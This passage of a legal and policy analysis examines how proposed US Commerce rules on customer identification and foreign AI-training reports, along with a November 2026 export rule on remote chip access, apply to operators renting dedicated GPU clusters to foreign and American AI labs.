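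The purchase of the machines is better documented. Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, reported that Datasection agreed to buy 1,250 servers with 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips for a site in Sydney. The prices come from a weaker source, an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC:

| Site | Chips | Price of the chips | Customer contract |
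|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 5,000 B200 | $272 million | $406 million over three years |
| Sydney | 10,000 B300 at first | $521 million | $800 million over three years |

The figures add up to 15,000 chips and about $1.2 billion in contracts, which fits the *Financial Times* report well. Osaka is the safer example of a working cluster, because Datasection warned in April 2026 of delays in Sydney, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. "A significant portion" might also mean that Tencent doesn't have exclusive use of every machine, but the proposal's tests don't depend on whether it does.

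If these reports are right, the Osaka cluster falls outside the proposal. Datasection is a Japanese company, it owns the chips, and they run in Japan. The only American element is Nvidia, which designed the chips but has no part in renting them out.

The only uncertainty is the third party. If it is foreign, the answer doesn't change. If it were American and rented the machines from Datasection to re-rent them to Tencent, it would be a U.S. provider. The same questions would then arise as for the Norwegian cluster, namely whether it "owns" the product and whether the reporting duty applies even if it doesn't. Neither newspaper's account, as quoted in these reports, suggests that the third party is American.

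Small changes in the ownership would produce quite different results for the same hall in Osaka and the same customer:

| Arrangement | Result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Japanese company buys the machines and rents them to the customer | No duties |
| American company's Japanese subsidiary does the same | No duties |
| American company's Japanese branch does the same | American company must identify the customer |
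| American company rents its machines to a Japanese company, which re-rents them | American company must make sure the Japanese company identifies the customer |
| American company rents the machines from a Japanese owner and re-rents them | Unclear |

Commerce would struggle to close this gap by amending the proposal, because the 2021 order defines both the provider and the product by their connection to a US person or US territory, and a foreign-owned cluster abroad has no connection to either. But the cluster does use American chips, so the government can exert influence over it through export controls. It used those controls in November 2026 against Chinese companies that rent Nvidia hardware abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

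## What duties remain when the lab is American

If an American lab rents the cluster, and no foreign individual owns or controls much of the lab, the proposal excludes the lab's account from nearly all its requirements, even though the cluster is still an IaaS product and the operator is still a U.S. provider. The operator still needs a written identification program, probably has to certify it to Commerce, and has to watch for new foreign owners.

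### Whom the operator has to check

Three definitions in the Department of Commerce's draft matter here.

- A customer is whoever contracts with the provider for an account, so here it is the company that signs for the cluster.
- A foreign customer is a customer that is not a U.S. person.
- A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

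Anyone located in the United States is a U.S. person, whatever their citizenship, and so is a U.S. citizen living abroad. A German founder living in San Francisco is therefore a U.S. person, but if that founder moves back to Germany, the lab acquires a foreign beneficial owner even if nobody has sold a share.

Section 7.302(d) states the exclusion for U.S. customers in two slightly different ways. In the first, the whole subpart stops applying to an account once the provider "determines" that the customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. In the second, the provider "verifies" this, using documents or other methods. Commerce wrote in the preamble that providers would not have to verify the identity of American customers, which supports the less demanding "determines" version. Under either version, the provider must use reasonable due diligence when someone claims to be a U.S.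 person. A certificate of incorporation and a signed list of large shareholders would probably be enough.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the draft sets no standard for establishing that a customer is American, and gives providers no assurance that they can rely on the customer's answer. The maximum civil penalty for a violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the underlying transaction. On a $2 billion cluster contract, that could be $4 billion. Commerce would be unlikely to seek anything close to that for an honest mistake about a shareholder, but the operator's lawyers would still want good evidence that the lab is American.

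### Four labs and their owners

Suppose the operator in Texas rents its 4,000 servers to one of four labs. The founders of the first two labs are in California, and no one else has substantial control of either lab.

| Lab that signs the contract | Owners | Is the account excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company | Two founders in California with 30 percent each; nobody else above 10 percent | Yes |
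| The same company after one founder sells | One founder in California with 30 percent; a Swiss citizen in Zurich with 26 percent | No |
| Delaware subsidiary of a foreign lab | Foreign parent with 100 percent; the parent's founder, who lives abroad, owns 40 percent of the parent | Almost certainly not |
| French company with no US office | Any | No |

The second lab is still an American customer, but the exclusion requires all the beneficial owners to be U.S. persons, so one shareholder in Zurich brings the account back under the rule. The operator would have to collect that shareholder's name, address and contact details, and verify their identity before opening the account. The rule would also require payment details and the IP addresses used to reach the account, which a passive investor presumably doesn't have. The operator might have to verify the California founder's identity as well.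 One passage in the preamble limits verification to foreign beneficial owners, but other passages in the preamble and one in the proposed regulation refer to beneficial owners in general.

Small changes in ownership can reverse the result. If the lab issues new shares equal to 5 percent of its existing ones and the Zurich investor buys none, the investor's stake falls from 26 percent to about 24.8 percent. The rule would then exclude the account, unless the investor has substantial control in some other way. A lab that frequently raises money could cross the 25 percent threshold several times during a six-year contract.

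The third lab is a U.S. person because it is a Delaware company, no matter who owns it. Its foreign parent is not a beneficial owner, because only individuals can be. The operator therefore has to identify the individuals who own the parent, and finds a founder abroad who indirectly owns 40 percent of the lab.

The draft doesn't specify how to count indirect stakes. Suppose someone abroad owns 40 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a lab. Multiplying the two gives 24 percent, just under the threshold. But if 40 percent is enough to run the holding company, that person arguably controls the full 60 percent.

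A subsidiary of a large listed company is harder to classify. If the parent's biggest shareholder has 6 percent, nobody meets the 25 percent test, so the answer depends on substantial control. The parent's chief executive can presumably replace the subsidiary's managers, which looks like substantial control. But if directors in the United States actually make the subsidiary's decisions, the operator could plausibly conclude that the subsidiary has no foreign beneficial owner. The exclusion's wording may help Commerce, because it covers only accounts opened "for use by that U.S. person". If the parent's engineers abroad use the cluster, the account is arguably not for the subsidiary's use.

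The French lab is a foreign customer even if Americans own every share. The operator would have to collect everything on the list, including the places from which the lab will use the cluster and the date and time of each access. It would also have to verify the identities of the lab and its beneficial owners. If the lab opened a staffed office in San Francisco, it might count as "located in the United States", and whether it was a foreign customer would then depend on its shareholders, as it does for the Delaware lab.

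### Government funds and corporate investors

Oddly, the ownership test may miss big institutional investors. An individual in Zurich who owns 26 percent of a lab triggers a check, but a foreign government's investment fund that owns 49 percent may not, because the fund is an entity rather than an individual.

The operator would have to find an individual behind the fund. If one official can decide alone how the fund votes its shares, that official arguably "controls" 49 percent of the lab, but if a committee decides, perhaps no individual does. The same goes for a foreign technology company that takes a large stake.

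"Substantial control" could close some of this gap, but the Department of Commerce did not define it and asked the public what it should mean. A fund's right to veto the lab's budget or appoint its chief executive could reasonably count as substantial control, but that right belongs to the fund, not to a person. A director nominated by the fund doesn't control the lab with one vote out of nine.

Commerce could fix this by counting entities as beneficial owners. It justified the ownership checks by noting that the 2021 order requires providers to verify foreign persons and defines a person as "an individual or entity". That explanation would support counting entities at least as well as it supports the current wording. It is a bit thin in both cases, because the order is about a foreign person who "obtains an Account", and a shareholder does not obtain the lab's account.

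### What the operator still has to do

The exclusion applies to accounts, not to providers. An operator whose only customer is the first Delaware lab would still have these duties:

- It must maintain a written program that can establish whether a customer and its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. The program has to suit the operator's size, so it could be short.
- It must send Commerce a certification form and renew it every year. The form asks about staff numbers, a contact person, and the tools the operator uses to detect malicious activity and large training runs.
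- It must tell Commerce between certifications about significant changes to its business, its corporate structure or the program.
- It must hand over the program within ten days if Commerce asks for it. Commerce could also assess the operator's compliance or request an audit.

The operator could argue that it does not have to file a certification. Under section 7.304(d), a newly established provider must notify Commerce before "furnishing any foreign customer" with an account, which suggests that a new provider with no foreign customers can wait. Section 7.309 also mentions changes to a provider's business that make an identification program "unnecessary", though this may just mean that the company has stopped selling IaaS. But section 7.304(a) requires a certification from "each" provider and makes no exception for those with only American customers. Since failing to file is a violation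 and filing costs little, most operators would probably file.

The operator also has to notice when its customer stops qualifying for the exclusion. According to the preamble, the duty to verify returns if the account gains a foreign beneficial owner, or if the customer resells any of it to a foreign person. The program must therefore require customers to report new beneficial owners and include periodic checks. The exclusion is best read as lasting only while the customer qualifies, since otherwise the rule would require monitoring of an account it doesn't apply to.

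In practice, the operator's contract would require the lab to give notice before anyone passes 25 percent ownership or gains control, and before it sublets any machines. A clause that only copied the draft's wording would not cover the German founder who moves home, because the draft requires notice when a customer "adds" an owner, not when an existing owner leaves the country. The periodic checks might reveal the move later.

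### How much to ask an American lab

The preamble and the proposed regulation differ on what a provider must collect from American customers. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce applies the minimum list of information, from names to IP addresses, to "all prospective customers". Section 7.302(d)(1)(iii) requires that information only from potential foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, the provider decides what information it needs to establish that they are American.

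*Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reflects both versions, applying the minimum list to potential foreign customers in one passage and referring to the minimum data collection for "each customer" in another. The regulation should prevail if Commerce finalizes it as written, but the conflict between the two versions is a reason for Commerce to rewrite one of them.

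This matters more to a web host with a million customers than to the operator in Texas. The operator already has most of these details from billing the lab, so its main new task would be logging IP addresses. It also has to establish who owns the lab, which is more intrusive, but both versions require that.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed a much lighter test for business customers. A provider whose terms let it suspend service for illegal use could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US IP address, had a US billing address, or certified that it was a U.S. person. The provider would not have to ask American customers about their owners. That would reduce the operator's work, but it would end the checks on the Zurich shareholder and on the foreign lab's subsidiary. Even the French lab could be treated as American if it used a New York billing address.

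### Why the rule is about foreigners

The legal basis explains the exclusion. Both executive orders rely on IEEPA, a 1977 statute that Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, describe as a branch of the older Trading with the Enemy Act. The older law lets a president regulate purely domestic transactions in wartime, but IEEPA, according to the encyclopedia entry *International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977)*, does not. IEEPA's central provision, quoted in a Department of Justice opinion, covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest".

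Two trade groups argued that the proposal goes too far even with the exclusion. CCIA (2024) and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition reasoned roughly as follows:

1. IEEPA does not cover a transaction in which no foreigner has an interest.
2. A provider can identify its foreign customers only by checking everyone.
3. The proposal therefore regulates dealings between Americans, which Congress did not authorize.

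Both groups cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision that limited IEEPA to transactions involving foreign property or attempts to exercise rights over it. The Consumer Choice Center also complained of privacy risks for domestic users and "extralegal" authority for law enforcement in its *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024).

The argument is serious, but Commerce has a decent answer. IEEPA, as quoted in a court opinion on OpenJurist, also lets the President require "any person" to keep records and supply information about property in which a foreign national has or has had an interest, or as otherwise necessary for enforcement. Asking a customer whether it is foreign seems a fairly modest use of that power. *Dames & Moore* is also rather different, since the relevant passage concerned Americans' lawsuits against Iran.

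The commenters' argument is strongest for services with millions of American users, who would all have to identify themselves so that providers could find the foreign users. It is weaker for a dedicated cluster, where the operator asks one company about its owners and can stop once it learns they are all American. Still, if a court accepted the argument in full, the whole identification scheme would be at risk, because a provider cannot exempt Americans without first identifying them.

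It isn't obvious that someone in Zurich with 26 percent of the second Delaware lab's shares has an "interest" in the cluster contract, because the contract belongs to the company, not to its shareholders. "Any interest" is broad wording, and a court might well accept an indirect interest. But the 25 percent threshold comes from Commerce, not from IEEPA.

### Exempting single-tenant contracts

Under section 7.306, the Secretary can exempt any "specific type of Account or lessee", and single-tenant contracts could be such a type. Commerce might, for example, define the type as any contract that reserves at least 1,000 machines for one named customer for a year or more and forbids subletting.

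The case for exempting these contracts is that the customer can't easily abandon the account and the operator knows who the customer is. But under the draft, the Secretary must also find that the provider, reseller, account or lessee "implements security best practices" to deter abuse, and a long contract isn't a security practice. Commerce made this finding mandatory in the draft, which provides that the exemption standards "will include" it. By Commerce's own account, the 2021 order provides only that they "may include" it. In a final rule, Commerce could return to the order's wording and exempt these contracts simply because they are low-risk.

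As drafted, the normal way to qualify is an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would have to:

- identify warning signs of malicious activity, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual behavior on an account
- detect those signs and respond to them, for instance by monitoring or closing the account
- keep the program up to date and train staff to run it
- get approval from its board or a senior manager.

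The Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperates with law enforcement and takes part in an industry consortium to share data on abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology said in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* that it was studying how such a consortium might work.

A bare-metal operator would find some of this difficult because it can't see what software the lab runs. It could watch network traffic and respond to complaints from victims, and that might be enough, since the program has to suit the provider's size and products. The operator of a managed cluster could do more, though a lab might not want close monitoring.

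The draft is also unclear about how a provider would seek an exemption for a type of account. Its procedure refers only to exemptions for the provider itself or one of its foreign resellers, but according to the preamble, a provider could also apply for a type of account or lessee. An operator with one cluster could avoid this uncertainty by seeking an exemption for itself.

An exemption would hardly be worth the effort for an operator whose only customer is a fully American lab. It would replace a short identification program with a longer deterrence program, and the yearly certification with a yearly notice. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the deterrence program would likely burden providers in general more than the identity checks would. An operator renting to the French lab would have more to gain, but it would still avoid checks on only one customer.

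The exemption would also be a risky basis for a six-year contract, because the Secretary could revoke it at any time. CCIA objected that the draft provides no notice, appeal or grace period. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a deadline for decisions, written reasons for a refusal, and at least two years to set up an identification program after a decision, which is more time than an operator with one customer would need.

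The Chamber also suggested limiting identity checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting customers from close allies, including NATO members. Either change would help operators of dedicated clusters more than the deterrence program would, because the Texas operator would no longer have to check the French lab and would not have to prove anything about its own security.

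## When training for a foreign person must be reported

An operator that rents a whole cluster to a foreign AI lab would probably have to report the contract to Commerce within 15 days of signing it, even if the contract doesn't specify a training run. It would rarely have to report anything about an American lab. Both conclusions depend on Commerce having decided which AI models count, which it apparently never did. The reporting requirement would also need a new legal basis, because President Trump revoked the executive order it relied on.

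### The trigger, the deadlines and the report

Section 7.308 of the Department of Commerce's draft requires a report when four conditions hold:

1. The company is a U.S. IaaS provider.
2. It has "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person.
3. The transaction "results or could result" in the training of an AI model.
4. The model is large and has potential capabilities that someone could use in malicious cyber activity (a "covered model" below).

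Training is any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it includes adapting an existing model as well as building a new one. A contract that starts outside the rule can come under it later if a change of plans means it could lead to a covered model.

All the deadlines are in calendar days.

| Report | Who files it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own customer | Provider, to Commerce | 15 days after the transaction, or after learning of it |
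| Foreign reseller's customer | Reseller, to the provider | 15 days, counted the same way |
| Reseller's report, passed on | Provider, to Commerce | 30 days after the transaction |
| Answers to Commerce's questions | Provider, to Commerce | 15 days after the request |
| Correction of an error | Provider, to Commerce | 15 days after learning of the error |

The American provider's 30-day deadline can pass before the reseller's does, because it runs from the transaction, while the reseller's can run from the day somebody learns what the customer is doing. If a Singaporean reseller discovers in the third month that its customer is training a covered model, the American provider has already missed its deadline.

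If a reseller fails to report, the provider must first ask it for written proof that it has complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller doesn't provide that proof, the provider must suspend the service until the reseller gives adequate assurances. If the reseller has resold a whole cluster to one lab, the suspension also stops the lab's work on that cluster.

The first half of each report identifies the foreign person, with much the same details as the identity checks plus the places the training request came from. The second half describes the training run:

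- the estimated number of computational operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip
- policies for protecting the trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model
- security incidents in the last four years that gave someone unauthorized access to model weights or source code, or did other major damage.

A bare-metal operator knows the type of chip but would have to get nearly everything else on this list from the lab. It would then have to certify to Commerce that the report is true, correct and complete.

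### A six-year contract that names no model

Commerce included examples in section 7.308 to show what it means by a covered transaction. Three of them matter here.

- Example 1: A foreign company signs an agreement to train a particular model on a U.S. provider's machines. The specifications meet the technical conditions for a covered model.
- Example 2: An American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for using its computing infrastructure. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model.
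- Example 3: An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The planned model doesn't meet the technical conditions, but changes during training, or new findings about what the model can do, give the American company reason to believe that it will.

In Example 3 the deal becomes covered partway through. The other two are covered from the start.

Suppose the French lab with no US office rents all 4,000 servers in Texas for six years. The contract lets it run any lawful software and doesn't specify a model, a date or an amount of computation.

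Example 1 is a poor match because the parties had agreed on a model. Example 2 is much closer because computing credits, like a dedicated cluster, let the holder use machines for any purpose. The investor's deal is covered because of what the investor has reason to believe about the other company's plans. An operator that has spent months negotiating with a company whose business is training large models has at least as much reason for such a belief. Signing the contract is therefore probably a covered transaction in itself, and the 15 days would start then.

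"Could result" makes more sense as a real prospect that the customer will train a large model, judged by what the provider knows, than as a test of what the machines can physically do. Example 2 points to this narrower meaning, since the investor's beliefs would be irrelevant if capacity alone were enough. The operator's best reply is that a capacity test would also cover renting the same hall to a French film studio for rendering, which Commerce can hardly have wanted. The narrower reading excludes the film studio but still covers an AI lab.

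The case is harder if a lab wants the cluster only for inference (running finished models for users), because the same machines can usually also train models. If the French lab credibly plans only inference, the contract may not be covered when it is signed. It would become covered if the lab switched to training, and the operator would have 15 days from learning of the switch to report it.

The draft is also unclear about how many reports the operator has to file. Section 7.308 requires a report on each covered transaction, and a six-year lease is one transaction, although the lab might train dozens of models under it. Yet the report has to give a start date, a finish date and a number of operations, as if each contract were for one run. The provision on changed plans doesn't solve this, because it applies only to contracts that were not covered originally, and the duty to correct a report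 applies only to reports that were inaccurate when filed. Under a literal reading, the operator could describe the first run and never mention the others unless Commerce asked about them. Commerce may have intended a report on each run, since the literal reading would defeat much of the purpose of reporting and the preamble refers to reporting "instances of training runs".

The exclusion for American labs without foreign beneficial owners also applies to the reporting requirement in section 7.308. It does not cover a Delaware subsidiary that trains a model for its foreign parent, because that transaction is "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person.

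The Delaware lab with a 26 percent shareholder in Zurich falls between these cases. The exclusion doesn't apply, but the lab is American and trains models for itself, and a company doesn't ordinarily work on behalf of someone who owns a quarter of it. Commerce could argue that a foreign owner might be enough, because the report must name the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer". But that phrase comes from an instruction about filling in a form, which seems a weak basis for the argument.

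### Models trained to order

The draft is inconsistent about models trained to order. The buyer never runs any software on the cluster, so the deal fails the software condition for an IaaS product, but Example 3 treats this kind of deal as covered.

The examples add to the confusion by describing the American company inconsistently. Commerce calls it "a U.S. IaaS provider" in Example 1 but only "a U.S. person" in Examples 3 and 4, with no sign that it rents machines to anyone. In Example 4, Commerce also says that the company is responsible for reporting the run.

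The conflict disappears if being a provider depends on the company rather than the deal. An American company is a provider if it offers any IaaS product, and section 7.308 doesn't limit its reports to transactions for such a product. A cloud company that rents servers to thousands of customers would therefore have to report a model it trains to order for a foreign buyer, even if that buyer isn't renting anything. Example 3 would then show what a covered transaction is, and the main text would determine who has to report it. A company that trains models but doesn't rent out machines wouldn't have to report.

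The alternative is to take the examples at face value, so that anyone in the United States who trains a covered model for a foreign person must report it. Example 4 supports this reading because Commerce states the duty without any condition about the company's other business. It would also prevent a foreign company from avoiding a report by hiring an American firm to do the training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists a U.S. person's agreement to train such a model for a foreign person among the covered transactions. But the firm also describes reporting as a duty of providers and resellers, so its summary doesn't clearly support either reading.

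| American company that trains the model | If only providers report | If the examples control |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that also rents out servers | Reports | Reports |
| AI lab that owns its machines and rents none out | No report | Reports |
| AI lab that rents its cluster from an operator | Lab doesn't report; operator probably doesn't either | Lab reports |

The better interpretation is that the duty applies only to providers. The main text places it on "each U.S. IaaS provider", and an example normally illustrates a rule without extending it to new people. The 2023 order also covered only cases where a foreign person "transacts with that United States IaaS provider" to train a model, so Commerce had no evident authority under it to regulate anyone else.

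In the last row, the operator is a provider, but its customer is an American lab that uses the cluster itself. Under this interpretation, if the lab's owners are also American, the exclusion probably applies and nobody has to report the training. Commerce would need broader authority than the 2023 order gave it to require a report in such cases.

A later export rule indicates that Commerce saw training AI models for customers as something cloud companies do. In January 2025, Commerce published a warning sign for U.S. IaaS providers "training an advanced AI model for a customer" that is the American subsidiary of a foreign company, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. That doesn't mean Commerce regarded everyone who does such training as a cloud company. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of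 AI policy documents, also lists the rule as defunct.

The choice matters less where the buyer supplies its own training code and the operator's staff only start the run. The buyer is still running software it chose, so the operator would struggle to argue that the service isn't an IaaS product.

### What an operator has to know

Under the draft, a provider has "knowledge" of something if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. The Department of Commerce would infer that awareness from evidence that the provider consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided them. The department took the definition from its export rules, which have used the "high probability" standard since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog.

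In one place, the preamble goes further and describes it as a violation to fail to report a transaction that a provider "knows or should know" of. That wording arguably covers a careless provider that never noticed the signs, even though it didn't consciously disregard anything. The regulation's own definition should prevail.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the definition assumes providers know what their customers run. It said providers have no means of monitoring this, so they can't tell when someone is training an AI model, let alone whether the model meets technical conditions that Commerce has yet to write. It added that most providers don't employ anyone who could judge.

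A company with a million small accounts can reasonably object that it can't see its customers' code. A bare-metal operator can't see the French lab's code either, but it knows that the lab is its only customer, how many chips the lab reserved and what kind of network the lab ordered. It has probably also read the lab's announcements about its next model. Together those facts make training very likely. They don't show how many operations a particular run will use, which could matter a great deal for a smaller lab near the threshold.

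The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has guidance for exporters that shows how this standard works in practice, though it was not written for cloud companies. Under the guidance, a company may rely on what its customer says unless there are "red flags", circumstances that should make it suspicious, in which case it must ask questions. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing how they intend to use the product. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

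One of the listed red flags is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Similarly, the French lab might say it will use the cluster only for inference but insist on an expensive network that lets all 32,000 chips work on one task. Inference seldom needs such a network, so the operator should ask why the lab wants it. The operator can accept an explanation that makes sense.

The draft doesn't expressly require anyone to monitor workloads. But the certification form calls for a description of how each provider identifies foreign training and detects large runs. Morrison Foerster concluded that the proposal imposes "significant monitoring obligations". For a single-tenant operator, asking the lab before each large run might well be adequate, but nothing in the draft confirms this.

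The coalition proposed letting providers rely on a certificate from the customer stating whether its model meets the technical conditions. This is sensible for facts only the customer knows, such as the number of operations. It also suits dedicated clusters, where the operator would need certificates from only one customer.

The certificate shouldn't protect an operator that has good reason to think it is false. The coalition cited a similar limit when it argued for easier identity checks, pointing to federal captioning rules that let video distributors rely on programmers' certificates unless they knew or should have known that a certificate was false. A limit like that would bring the proposal close to what Commerce already tells exporters.

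A lab whose false certificate led to a false report might itself be liable, because section 7.309 prohibits making false statements to Commerce "directly or indirectly through any other person". But it would be hard to collect a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

### The technical conditions Commerce never set

Commerce planned to define covered models more precisely in later "interpretive rules", possibly by setting a minimum amount of computation. It doesn't appear to have published any.

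A separate Commerce proposal from September 2024 also contains technical thresholds, but they don't define a covered model under section 7.308. That proposal implements section 4.2(a)(i) of the 2023 order, as the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News (2024) noted, whereas the reports on foreign training come from section 4.2(c). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly reports by "covered U.S. persons" that develop advanced models or possess large clusters.

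Executive Order 14110 set an interim test for which models counted, to apply until Commerce set its own. A model met the test if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center, with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

Assume that the Texas cluster uses Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, and that training achieves 40 percent of that:

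- 32,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second = about 1.3 × 10^19 per second
- 10^26 ÷ (1.3 × 10^19) = about 7.8 million seconds, or 90 days
- theoretical maximum: 32,000 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^19 per second

The lab could reach the first threshold in three months, but the cluster has only about a third of the capacity that the stopgap required. OpenAI's site in Abilene, with about 400,000 newer chips planned, would easily exceed that capacity requirement. But Commerce didn't copy the stopgap into its draft, and the stopgap lapsed with the order.

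If Commerce finalized section 7.308 without technical conditions, an operator could argue that no model is covered yet. Commerce could answer that the draft's general definition still applies, because under the draft a model counts "if" it meets the technical conditions set later, not "only if" it does. The general definition covers models that meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" and have capabilities that could aid activities like finding software vulnerabilities. A dual-use foundation model has, among other things, at least tens of billions of parameters, and it performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious security risk.

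The general definition is very broad. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that any model able to write computer code has the "potential capabilities" in question, which includes most recent language models. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought that even generating phone numbers to dial might qualify. A court would probably hesitate to penalize a small provider under such a vague standard. It would be less sympathetic to an operator serving a lab that trains some of the world's largest models, because those models fit almost any version of the definition.

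Publishing the conditions as interpretive rules would also create a legal problem. Agencies can issue such rules without asking for public comment because the rules only explain what a regulation already means. But Commerce wrote in the preamble that its determination would be "binding", and a number like 10^26 can't be deduced from the words "large AI model". The coalition argued that Commerce must invite comments first. It cited *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture*, a 1996 appeals court decision that rejected an eight-foot minimum for fences around dangerous animals because the department had presented it only as an interpretation. The coalition is probably right, and inviting comments would be a simple remedy.

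Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended a computing threshold, which they considered imperfect but probably the best option. A threshold set too low would give Commerce more reports than it can review, and one set too high would miss smaller dangerous models. They also warned that a developer may be able to split a training run between several providers so that none of them handles enough computation to have to report it. A lab that already rents clusters from several companies would be well placed to do this, if its training methods can work over the slower links between sites.

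### Whether to wait for allies

Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised Commerce not to require the training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. They expected allied governments to worry about their companies' privacy and intellectual property. They also expected foreign developers to move to non-American providers, which would hurt American cloud companies and leave Commerce with less information.

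The report's contents explain the first concern. The company renting the cluster to the French lab would tell the US government when the lab's next model starts training, how large it is, how the lab protects the weights and whether anyone has stolen them. The second concern is stronger for dedicated clusters than for ordinary cloud accounts, since one large customer's commitment can pay for a foreign-owned cluster abroad.

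Going ahead alone would avoid waiting for allies, who might take years to agree, and reports covering only American providers would still give Commerce some information it lacks. But the United States has already acted alone on Chinese companies through export controls. Since November 2026, it has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply these companies with "significant" computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That makes the reports less urgent, since they would mostly concern labs in friendly countries.

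Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned why Commerce wanted to monitor training at all, because much of the harm a model can do depends on how people use it, and an attacker may not need to train anything. Criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta released for anyone to download. They suggested that Commerce might do better to look for harmful uses of finished models on rented machines, if that is technically possible. Detecting such uses would be harder for a bare-metal operator than reporting training, because an attacker can run a downloaded model on a single server, while a large training run needs a large cluster.

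## How other rules draw the line

The proposed rule requires an identity check only if the contract is for an IaaS product, regardless of how large the cluster is or who uses it. Other US rules and bills apply instead to the chips, or to possessing a cluster, running one, or accessing one over a network.

The starting point matters most when a lab brings its own machines. Two contracts are enough to compare the rules. The proposal almost certainly covers the first, the bare-metal rental described earlier, with 4,000 servers and 32,000 chips. It almost certainly doesn't cover the second, a site lease under which the lab installs 4,000 of its own servers in someone else's data hall.

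### The export rule of November 2026

Unlike the proposal, Commerce's export rule on remote access (federal identification number 0694-AK50) is already in force. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies before the public comments on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

BIS, which issued it, presented the purpose in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI.)

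As the Department of Commerce describes it, the new control works like this:

1. A company is about to export advanced chips, send them on from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country.
2. It has "knowledge" that they are for a data center that will provide "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power.
3. The access is "to or for" a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China.
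4. The company then needs a license, which Commerce considers case by case.

None of these steps depends on whether the customer can install its own software, a question central to the proposal. The word "for" might even cover a model that a foreign company trains to order for a Chinese buyer. The control also covers running finished models, whereas the proposal's reports cover only training. Commerce exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, but a bare-metal operator would have to ask its tenant before relying on that exemption.

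### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

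- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips, or about 94 servers with eight chips each
- The 4,000-server hall: 32,000 × 16,000 = 512 million TPP, about 43 times the threshold

Any cluster that a company reserves for training large models will exceed this threshold. The threshold matters more to an ordinary cloud company that serves a few Chinese customers from a shared data hall.

The rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance work and copy data, so that they operate as a unified whole. If a Chinese lab rents 500 H100s in each of three linked data centers, the total is 24 million TPP and the rule applies. If the data centers aren't linked, each provides only 8 million TPP and none crosses the threshold. A lab could avoid the rule this way, but it would get three small clusters instead of one large one.

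### How a rule about chips reaches a rental

BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to US export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not abandon it entirely.

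The export regulations govern what happens to the chip. They treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the machine. Suppose a Norwegian operator imports 4,000 servers for a French lab, and a Chinese lab takes over the data hall two years later. That change of use needs a license. The Department of Commerce makes the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" responsible for getting it.

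Data centers already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Commerce called the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Morrison Foerster considered some statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to contest them, since BIS had told the industry for years that the rules didn't cover this kind of service.

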